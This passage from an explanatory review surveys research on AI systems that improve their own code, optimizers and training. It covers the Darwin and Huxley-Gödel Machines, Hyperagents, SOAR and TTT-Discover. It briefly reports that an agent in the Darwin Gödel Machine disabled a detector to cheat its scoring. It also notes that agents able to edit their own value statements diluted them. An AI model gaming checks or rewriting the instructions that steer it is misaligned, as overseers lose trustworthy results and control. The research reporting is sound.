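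The chosen optimizer, RS-MR, modifies an existing one called Muon. It evens out the rows of each weight matrix's update and makes smaller changes to blocks of weights where the latest data conflict with the recent trend. In a final test on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, it reached 0.7984 bits per byte, 0.57% better than Muon's 0.8029. It outperformed Muon at every checkpoint and needed only 0.39% more memory for its own records.

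This is encouraging, since RS-MR kept its advantage in a model far larger than the ones in autoresearch. But Li and colleagues chose RS-MR partly for its results in long runs like this one, so the margin may be slightly overstated. Training also stopped after 3.15 billion tokens, about three per parameter, which is far fewer than developers normally use. Li and colleagues say the optimizer needs tests on larger models and longer runs.

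A gain also has to carry over to new tasks. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) studied an agent that rewrites the optimizer while a model is training. Between runs, a second agent revises the instructions, notes and code that the first agent starts with. Five generations on three small training tasks produced a guide that improved results on those tasks for all three language models tested.

On six tasks that the search had not used, the evolved guide raised GPT-5.5's average score from −0.36 to 3.11. A score of zero matches the ordinary training recipe, and one unit is the typical variation between that recipe's runs. Claude Opus 5.5, the model used to evolve the guide, improved on four of the six tasks, but its average fell. Performance on new machine-learning tasks peaked early in the search and then declined as the guide became more specialised.

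Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, tested whether gains found in short training runs survive longer ones. They evolved optimizers in which a small neural network learns to steer a conventional search. These optimizers solve general numerical problems and don't train language models. During evolution, each network trained for five passes through its problems. Yu and colleagues report that the winners, after training for 20 passes, beat the best human-designed methods on three kinds of problem. This supports using short runs to find candidates, but a fourfold increase in training is small compared with the step from a five-minute experiment to a frontier model. Of the results in this section, only the Gemini kernel produced a measured saving in training a leading model, and it was 1%.

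## Agents that rewrite their own code

### Proof before change

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, any known facts about the environment, and the goal. A typical goal is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards,

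$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

where $t$ is the present moment, $T$ is the end of the machine's life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$.

While the solver works, the searcher tries pairs of a replacement program and a proof. The proof must show that switching to the replacement now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting. For this reason, a Gödel machine can't get stuck at a local optimum the way an evolutionary search can.

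But the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A real machine would also run out of time or memory before finding many of the proofs that do exist.

For an agent built on a language model, proving that a change to its code will help is hopeless in practice. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, point out that a tool for running a project's tests may help a coding agent in one setup and hinder it in another, depending on how its model was trained and what the task is. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the effect, but it can be measured by making the change, running the agent on some tasks and comparing the scores.

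Testing requires a way to evaluate results automatically, which earlier attempts often lacked. EURISKO, a 1980s program, could edit its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote. Coding benchmarks can now automate much of that evaluation. The survey separates changes to an agent's scaffold from changes to its model's weights, and describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives change only the scaffold.

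### STOP and ADAS

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a solution and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the best. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. Its score is the average result it achieves on a set of other tasks:

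$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the language model, and each task in the set $D$ consists of a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$. Each round applies the current improver to itself, so that $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule selects some of the bits and labels each string by whether the selected bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The program has to predict the labels of new strings after seeing examples, a few of them mislabelled. Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over the first rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A good improver produced with GPT-4 also beat the original on five tasks it had not seen. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6%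 to 22.1% on a variant of the quadratic assignment problem.

Zelikman and colleagues do not regard this as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also note that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) uses a "meta agent" to design other agents. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new design and writes it as code. It reviews the design twice for novelty and can make up to five repairs if the code fails. A successful design can inspire later ones through the archive, but the meta agent's own code stays fixed. STOP does change its improver's code, but it keeps no archive of earlier versions to return to.

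### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine has both a changing improver and an archive. It starts with one coding agent, a small Python program around a frozen language model. The agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw a parent agent from the archive.
2. Give a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
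3. Have the parent carry out the request in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child in stages, as described earlier.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's accuracy and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. ShinkaEvolve's rule has the same form, but with the median score in place of the fixed 0.5. With these settings, an agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to be chosen as a childless agent that solves only 20%. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible, since they have no failures to learn from.

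The second step limits how far the agent directs its own development. A different model, o1, decides what to change, using a prompt that people wrote and the agent can't edit. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time, and they see no fundamental obstacle to the agent doing its own diagnosis. The record that o1 reads also includes the benchmark's hidden tests, so o1 could have suggested building particular answers into the agent. The researchers inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

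Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The separate search on Polyglot raised the share from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Programmers could have added such features by hand. On contest mathematics, a plain majority vote beat the scaffolds that three automatic searches had found.

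A newer model has since matched these 2025 scores without any self-modification. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a starting agent that no search had improved solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified using the small model GPT-5 mini. Researchers have also become concerned that models may have trained on SWE-bench tasks, so Wang and colleagues added a test on the more recent SWE-bench-Live. The 2025 scores are still useful for comparing versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine that ran on the same model.

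### What self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot figures are for the 50 tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

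Without an archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad change could harm every later version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have lost that lineage.

The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. The original agent made every edit with its crude tools and still achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points gained on SWE-bench. Ordinary agent design by a fixed improver can therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the gain, and self-modification seems to have added the other 11 points.

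Some direct evidence supports that reading. In the full system, 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the original agent made the edits. This gain makes sense because a better file-editing tool helps an agent both fix other people's software and change its own code. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the full system's result there was not due to luck.

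However, a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 to produce the same number of agents. Better agents reach the longer tests more often and tend to use more computation per task, which probably explains much of the difference in cost. Nobody ran the fixed version for another $12,000, so the 11 points may overstate what self-modification adds for a given budget, though Zhang and colleagues argue that the fixed version's progress had already tapered off.

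The evolved agents also raised the scores of other models, but by very different amounts. The agent from the SWE-bench search raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent from the Polyglot search, which had evolved with o3-mini, raised two Claude models by just over one point each. The Polyglot gains are too small to show that the improvements generalize, although Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that they do. Some of the changes found in the Polyglot search may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

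### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high benchmark score as a sign that an agent will produce good children. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score is only loosely related to how good its children are. An agent can solve many tasks and still make poor changes to its own code, while a mediocre agent may have a feature that helps its descendants.

Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate of an agent's promise is the share of all tests in its clade that succeeded:

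$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{successes in the clade of } a}{\text{successes} + \text{failures in the clade of } a}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agent A solved six of its ten tasks, but its children solved only 12 of 40. Agent B solved four of ten, and its children solved 26 of 40. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives an estimate of 18/50, or 36%, for A and 30/50, or 60%, for B. A has the higher score of its own, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value near each agent's estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so new lines are sometimes chosen.

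The system also tests agents on one task at a time and can stop testing a poor agent early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

A theorem shows that the search could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it had the exact quality of the best agent each clade would eventually produce. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs uses no resources. The real system only estimates this quality from past tests, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate it but doesn't guarantee good results.

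Wang and colleagues compared clade estimates with the best result that each agent's descendants achieved. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.78 for clade estimates and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores when agents with more tests were given more weight. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the correlation was much higher for clade estimates with or without the weighting.

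Three systems started from the same agent, with up to 800 tests. One of them was SICA, a coding agent that edits its full codebase and, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), uses its best version to make the next change.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
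| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

Scores of 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 tasks correspond to 34 and 32 correct. A lead of two tasks is weak evidence of a better search, particularly since all 60 tasks come from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx. The time savings are much larger, but some of them probably come from keeping every processor busy rather than from choosing better parents, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new test or edit whenever a processor is free.

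A longer run of 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified raised accuracy from 53.2% to 61.4%, above the best human-designed agent on the leaderboard that used GPT-5 mini. The search had selected its agent on those same tasks, so the agent's results on other tasks are more informative. On the SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had never used, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human design, with the same model. The improvement therefore carried over to new tasks, and the agent roughly matched human designs, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by "human-level".

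### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because it is tested on programming and also modifies itself by programming. If it were tested on writing poetry instead, getting better at the task would not make it better at editing its own Python code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; revised November 2026) addresses this by letting the search change the improver too.

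A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It can read the archive and all earlier test results, and it chooses what to change without a separate diagnosis. Parent selection works much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the midpoint of the formula rises with the average of the three best scores.

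This generality brought no advantage in coding. Five runs of 80 iterations each raised the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers kept the older models to allow a direct comparison, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

Each run optimised the other two tasks together for 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's performance during training. The search used a walking task, and the final test required a reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

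| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The human-designed reward is based on the robot's height, so the robot learns to stand tall. With the hyperagents' rewards, it almost always learned to jump. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task, but they did not need anyone to rewrite the improvement instructions for each field.

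The zero scores for paper review exaggerate the gains. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its model knew nothing about papers. Figures in one agent's notes imply that accepted and rejected papers were equally common, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. An agent also got zero on most of the tasks if it failed a short preliminary test in either field. The improvement from 0.5 to 0.71 better reflects how much the agents learned about judging papers.

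### Measuring the ability to improve

A good final score doesn't show whether an agent has become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues measured that separately with a quantity called improvement@k. They freeze a meta agent, let it produce $k$ new task agents, and record how much the best one gains over the starting task agent $A$:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\dots,A_k\}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

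In the experiments, they picked the best agent on validation tasks and took the scores from separate test tasks.

The researchers tested the agents on a task new to them, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored them by their agreement with human experts. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robotics, choosing the one whose descendants had improved on it most and counting early gains more heavily than late ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges parents in a similar way. The researchers then gave each chosen hyperagent 50 attempts.

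The original meta agent had a median improvement of 0.0, while the transferred hyperagents reached 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave a median of 0.620, with all five runs between 0.55 and 0.66, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the new field. So the hyperagents had learned something about making changes that was useful outside the fields where they learned it.

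Much of the meta agents' work seems to have been record-keeping. Some wrote code to track scores across generations and see which changes had helped. Others kept notes. One wrote that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. Two generations later it recorded an over-correction, with 94% of papers accepted, and planned to set clearer criteria for rejection.

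This is the best evidence from any of these systems that an agent can improve its ability to improve. But part of the 0.63 came from learning to give a readable grade, since the starting score was again zero because of formatting. ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader consisting of one carefully written prompt, scores 0.670. The transferred agents had learned to get close to a competent human design within 50 attempts, while the original meta agent usually failed to produce a working grader.

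The advantage mostly disappeared with more time. After 200 iterations of the full system, with the meta agent free to change, runs that started from the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience helped the agents start faster, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level they could eventually reach. The search also improved on human work, raising accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% when it started from the human-built ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent.

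Several things stay outside the hyperagent's reach:

- the language model's weights
- the tasks and the code that scores them
- the number of iterations
- in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents

Keeping the scoring code out of agents' reach prevents the kind of cheating seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent disabled a detector. It also leaves people to define what counts as better. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They describe such improvement as a long-term motivation and suggest that later systems could also generate their own tasks and revise their own search strategy.

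### Directing an agent with values

An agent can use a score to tell which version of its code is better, but it still has to choose what to try next. It can replace an algorithm or tune it, and keep a risky idea or drop it. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tests whether a short statement of values in the agent's instructions affects these choices.

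The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. In each run, it had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes to improve a program for one of six tasks, including circle packing, the game 2048 and a programming-contest problem. Only the code and notes it saved carried over between sessions. The agent's own scaffold and instructions stayed fixed, so this was not self-improvement in the strict sense, although the researchers use the term. They did ten runs per task with each set of values.

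The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges them in two opposing pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The openness statement, for instance, was an instruction to prefer bold transformations to safe, small changes. One control group received a statement that the agent had no values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length.

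Liang and colleagues measured differences with Cliff's delta, the chance that a run with the values beats a control run minus the chance that it loses. Across all tasks, openness had a delta of +0.38 against runs with no values, which is equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons if there are no ties. Conservation had a delta of −0.27. On the contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run.

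The overall contrast between openness and conservation is much stronger evidence than the results for single tasks, because the study made dozens of comparisons. On 2048, for example, the irrelevant text did significantly worse than no values, which is hard to explain except by chance. Openness had no advantage on that game.

The values also affected the code. On the contest problem, every conservation run kept a column-based search, while every openness run switched to a different kind of search. Openness led to larger and more complex programs on all six tasks. On the two tasks where language-model reviewers rated maintainability, they rated the openness programs lower on average, a drawback not reflected in the scores. The effect also depended on how much the agent could change. In 2048, the spread between values was less than half as large when the agent could only tune a fixed game engine.

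The openness statement in this study works partly as a search strategy, because it is an instruction to explore. Gurkan and colleagues had already found that such wording affects the variety of single edits. This study found that it can also influence a series of sessions, each building on the code from the last. But the wording's effect is hard to predict from its meaning. When the researchers rewrote the openness statement as rules, outcomes or character traits, all three versions scored lower than the original. Openness also outperformed conservation with the cheaper Claude Sonnet, but not with Claude Haiku.

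In the main experiments, the software restored the value statement before every session. When Liang and colleagues let the agent revise its values on the contest problem, the differences between groups shrank to about a third, as openness runs got worse and conservation runs got better. Most of the revised statements became specific to the task and grew to several times their original length. An instruction meant to keep directing an agent is therefore better stored where the agent can't edit it. Hyperagents can rewrite their own prompts, so they could also rewrite a value statement placed there.

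## Training the language model inside the loop

A search with a frozen model fills the archive with good programs but leaves the model no better at writing them, which limits the search. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, found that a frozen model with seven billion parameters stopped getting better at a set of visual puzzles after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Bigger frozen models helped only up to a point. One with 32 billion parameters solved 25.3% of the puzzles, and one with 123 billion solved 26.3%.

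### Learning from failed programs

Pourcel and colleagues built a system called SOAR that trains the model on the results of its own search. The puzzles come from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. SOAR looks for a Python program that carries out the rule. One round works as follows:

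1. The model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle.
2. It makes 3,000 attempts to repair them, guided by the outputs they got wrong. Programs that solve more of the examples are more likely to get a repair attempt.
3. SOAR relabels programs from the search, including failures, as correct solutions to other puzzles. It also collects the repairs that worked.
4. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on this material, and starts the next round with the new version.

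Relabelling works because every program correctly solves some puzzle. Suppose the rule is to reverse a row of colours, and the examples are 1 2 3 → 3 2 1 and 4 0 5 → 5 0 4. The model writes a program that moves the last cell to the front, which gives 3 1 2 and 5 4 0. Both outputs are wrong, but the program solves a puzzle whose examples are 1 2 3 → 3 1 2 and 4 0 5 → 5 4 0. SOAR therefore trains the model to write this program when given that puzzle. In general, a program $f$ that fails on the examples $(x, y)$ becomes a correct answer for $(x, f(x))$.

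The benefit of relabelling failed programs depends on which ones are chosen. With 3,000 samples per puzzle, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% of the training puzzles before fine-tuning and 34.7% after fine-tuning on correct programs alone. Relabelling a random selection gave only 32.4%, perhaps because many faulty programs define puzzles that nobody would set. Relabelling 25 of the best and 25 of the worst programs for each puzzle gave 36.5%, about two points more than fine-tuning on correct programs alone.

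Four rounds raised the share of training puzzles solved by 27 percentage points for the smallest model and by 19 to 24 points for the others. For the 14-billion model, the first round gave about 10 of its 24 points. These gains partly reflect practice on the same puzzles, so the results on 400 separate test puzzles are more informative:

| Parameters | Frozen model | Trained on its own search | Trained on all five models' searches | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
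|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| 14 billion | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| 32 billion | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| 72 billion | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| 123 billion | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

Most of the improvement came from pooling the models' results. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than six points from its own attempts and another 13 from the pool, so it probably learned a good deal from larger models. But the largest model gained almost 12 points from the pool, which suggests that variety also helped. The pool also covered more rounds, so the table can't separate these effects.

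Relabelling also doesn't require the right answers, so SOAR could keep training on the test puzzles without seeing their solutions. This added three to five points, as the last column shows. A vote among all five models then solved 52%.

### Rewarding programs during a search

SOAR trains its model between searches, but reinforcement learning can update the model while a search is running, by making it more likely to write programs like those that scored well. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues did this in a loop modelled on FunSearch in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025). The three small models they trained found better programs than frozen versions of the same models on bin packing and two other optimization tasks. The average score rose in nearly every run, but improving the best scores took more careful tuning.

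*ThetaEvolve* applies reinforcement learning to several of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. At each step, the model writes 16 new versions of each of 32 parent programs. The reward is the new program's score, rescaled for some tasks. Bad answers get a penalty of −0.4 if they contain no edit, −0.3 if the edit changes nothing, −0.2 if the program returns no solution and −0.1 if the solution breaks the rules. Copying any program already in the archive also earns a penalty, because otherwise the model could get a high reward by repeating the best program so far.

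The table shows average results over three runs with an eight-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Better | Trained, 65 steps | Frozen, 65 steps | Frozen, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Largest determinant, 29 × 29 matrix | higher | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |

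Training the model gave better results than keeping it frozen on every task, even when the frozen model ran for about 50% more steps. Sixty-five steps produce 33,280 programs, so both versions made far more attempts than the few hundred typical of ShinkaEvolve. With that many attempts, the best frozen run also beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing, so training wasn't necessary to beat that result.

Training the model did not remove the need for an archive. When every attempt started from the initial program, the trained model did worse than a frozen model with an archive. A model can't learn to write an advanced program if it never produces one to be rewarded for.

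### Why the best result matters more than the average

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which suits a chatbot that has to answer well every time. A search for a record needs only one outstanding program. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, therefore changed the objective. Their method, TTT-Discover, maximizes a quantity that depends mainly on the highest rewards. Divided by $\beta$ to put it on the same scale as the reward $R$, it is

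$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.8, while another scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time. The second averages 0.55, so ordinary training would favour the first. With $\beta = 20$, the first still gets 0.8, but the second gets 0.885. TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ for each parent so that no update changes the model too abruptly. It also scores each parent by its best child rather than by the average of its children.

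Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. Each run cost about $500. The method lowered the upper bound on Erdős's overlap problem to 0.380876, from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, and also set a record on the first autocorrelation inequality. On the second autocorrelation inequality, it reached 0.959, short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961. Its code for an operation used in protein-structure prediction took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. In a second GPU competition, it did not significantly beat the best human entry.

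For the first GPU task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method. These times come from their own test machine:

| Version | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Training for the average reward | 1,986 |
| No training, reuse of earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Training, no reuse of earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| Neither | 5,352 |

Training for the average result helped little, while training for the best result cut the time by about 40%. Reusing earlier solutions mattered even more. Without this reuse, the trained model did barely better than 25,600 independent samples from the frozen model. The table appears to compare single runs, but these differences are large.

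The mathematical results are closer. Independent samples from the frozen model reached 0.380906 on Erdős's problem, which was already better than AlphaEvolve's result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with the same number of attempts, but its long prompts often left too little room for a complete answer, so this was a weak comparison.

### Written notes instead of new weights

A frozen model can also learn from experience if the system records the lessons. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the training from ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover and adds two sets of notes. One contains practical advice, such as how to avoid a recurring error. The other describes ideas that raised a program's score, which the model adapts to new parent programs.

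This method beat the published results from training in all nine comparisons, which covered five mathematical tasks and three models. On the three tasks where Liu and colleagues measured computation, it used 83% to 85% less. It lowered the bound on Erdős's problem again, to 0.380862. The margins are small, and each result seems to come from one run. But on the ThetaEvolve tasks, a single run with notes beat the best of three runs with training, so luck probably doesn't fully explain the results.

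Liu and colleagues also ran the frozen models without notes, and these matched or slightly beat the trained models in two of the nine comparisons. Combining notes with training gave worse results than notes alone on both tasks where they tried it. They did not test the GPU task on which TTT-Discover's training helped so much, so notes may not replace training everywhere.

Another way to save money is to train only a small adviser. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an eight-billion-parameter model learns which changes to suggest, and a larger frozen model writes the code. PACEvolve++, a later version of *PACEvolve*, divides the work in the same way. On a task about packing irregular pieces, training the adviser cost about 58% less than training gpt-oss-120b itself, and the score was almost as high, at 83.2 out of 100 compared with 83.7. Replacing the frozen model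 made much more difference than the choice of which model to train. When the stronger GLM-5.2 wrote the code, the score rose to 91.9.

### What carries over to other problems

TTT-Discover trains a model to solve one problem. The solution is kept, and the model doesn't need to be good at anything else. ThetaEvolve provides some evidence that skill learned on one problem can transfer to others. After training on circle packing, a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model made better average progress on two other mathematical tasks than the original model, and it often matched models trained directly on those tasks.

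This may be partly because the tasks share a format and the model had learned to write valid edits. Rewarding format alone did not help in ThetaEvolve's experiment on one task, but that experiment didn't test transfer.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, set out to train models that would improve on tasks they had not been trained on. They ran OpenEvolve on 371 tasks with a 397-billion-parameter model and recorded about 156,000 edits. They held out some tasks for testing and trained four models, with two to nine billion parameters, on edits from the rest that had raised the score. Across ten of the test tasks, the largest model improved by an average of 10.2%, and the other three by 1.6% to 3.4%.

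The 10.2% average gain depends heavily on circle packing, and without that task it falls to about 4%. The circle-packing score rose from 1.17 to 1.94, still far below the 2.541 of the hand-made grid. The small models learned from a much larger one, so this was not self-improvement. When Lee and colleagues added reinforcement learning on the target problem, the earlier training made almost no difference to the final mathematical results.

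### Training can narrow the search

A frozen model's proposals already tend to resemble one another, and rewarding the successful ones can make them more alike. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model that suggests improvements to AI training code. Versions of two simple ideas made up 51 of its 128 suggestions per round at first and 119 after 68 rounds. The average reward rose because these ideas reliably ran, but the best suggestion in each round showed no clear improvement.

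TTT-Discover's objective doesn't prevent this narrowing. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) sorted the correct solutions from short TTT-Discover runs on four mathematical tasks into families of algorithms. By epoch 5, the solutions were only as varied as about 1.6 equally common families. Riaz and colleagues then trained five sets of small weight adjustments to the same model and gave a bonus to programs on which the five disagreed. This kept the equivalent of 2.7 families and improved the best result on three of the four tasks.

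The point at which more training becomes harmful depends on the problem. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), one or two training steps worked best on GPU tasks where the reward gave frequent feedback, and further steps made the model worse. TTT-Discover benefited from 50 steps, though it also made 80 times as many attempts.

Other methods have kept more variety. Surina and colleagues' trained models produced programs with a greater number of distinct scores than the frozen models did. Their method starts each training phase from the original model and uses good programs from the whole search, not just recent ones. In SOAR, solutions became more alike for solved puzzles, while for unsolved puzzles variety fell after the first round and then levelled off.

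### Training a successor

All these methods adjust a pretrained model, and many change only a small set of added weights. A loop that trained its own successor would have to produce a new foundation model, which would then run the next search.

Published work covers parts of that process. Si and colleagues used frozen models to search for better ways to pretrain a 124-million-parameter language model. The search cut the training time needed to reach a fixed level of performance from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human-designed method took 2.1 minutes. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) evolves designs for other machine-learning models and tests them at an intermediate scale before full training. The resulting model did not take over the search in either case. AlphaEvolve came closer by speeding up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, but people still designed and trained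 the next Gemini.

Even small pretraining experiments use a lot of compute when run in bulk. The model in Si and colleagues' experiments was thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, but each candidate still trained for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. A batch of 128 therefore needed 1,024 GPUs, and the 68 rounds of reinforcement learning would have taken up to 29,000 GPU-hours.

Full training runs also limit the number of successive generations. If each run takes three months, a developer can complete only four in a row in a year. More hardware would let the developer train several candidates at once, but each would still cost as much as a full run, and the next generation would have to wait for the results.

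If each three-month generation made the next one 1% faster to train, ten generations would still take 28.7 months, down from 30. A developer can fit in many more rounds in the same time by fine-tuning an existing model, as SOAR does, but SOAR's gains shrank from round to round.

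## Conditions for self-accelerating improvement

Self-improvement accelerates only if each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If efficiency doubles every year, progress is steady, even though each doubling adds more than the last in absolute terms. A search that makes training 1% faster produces a one-off gain if it leads to no further improvements.

### Good's argument

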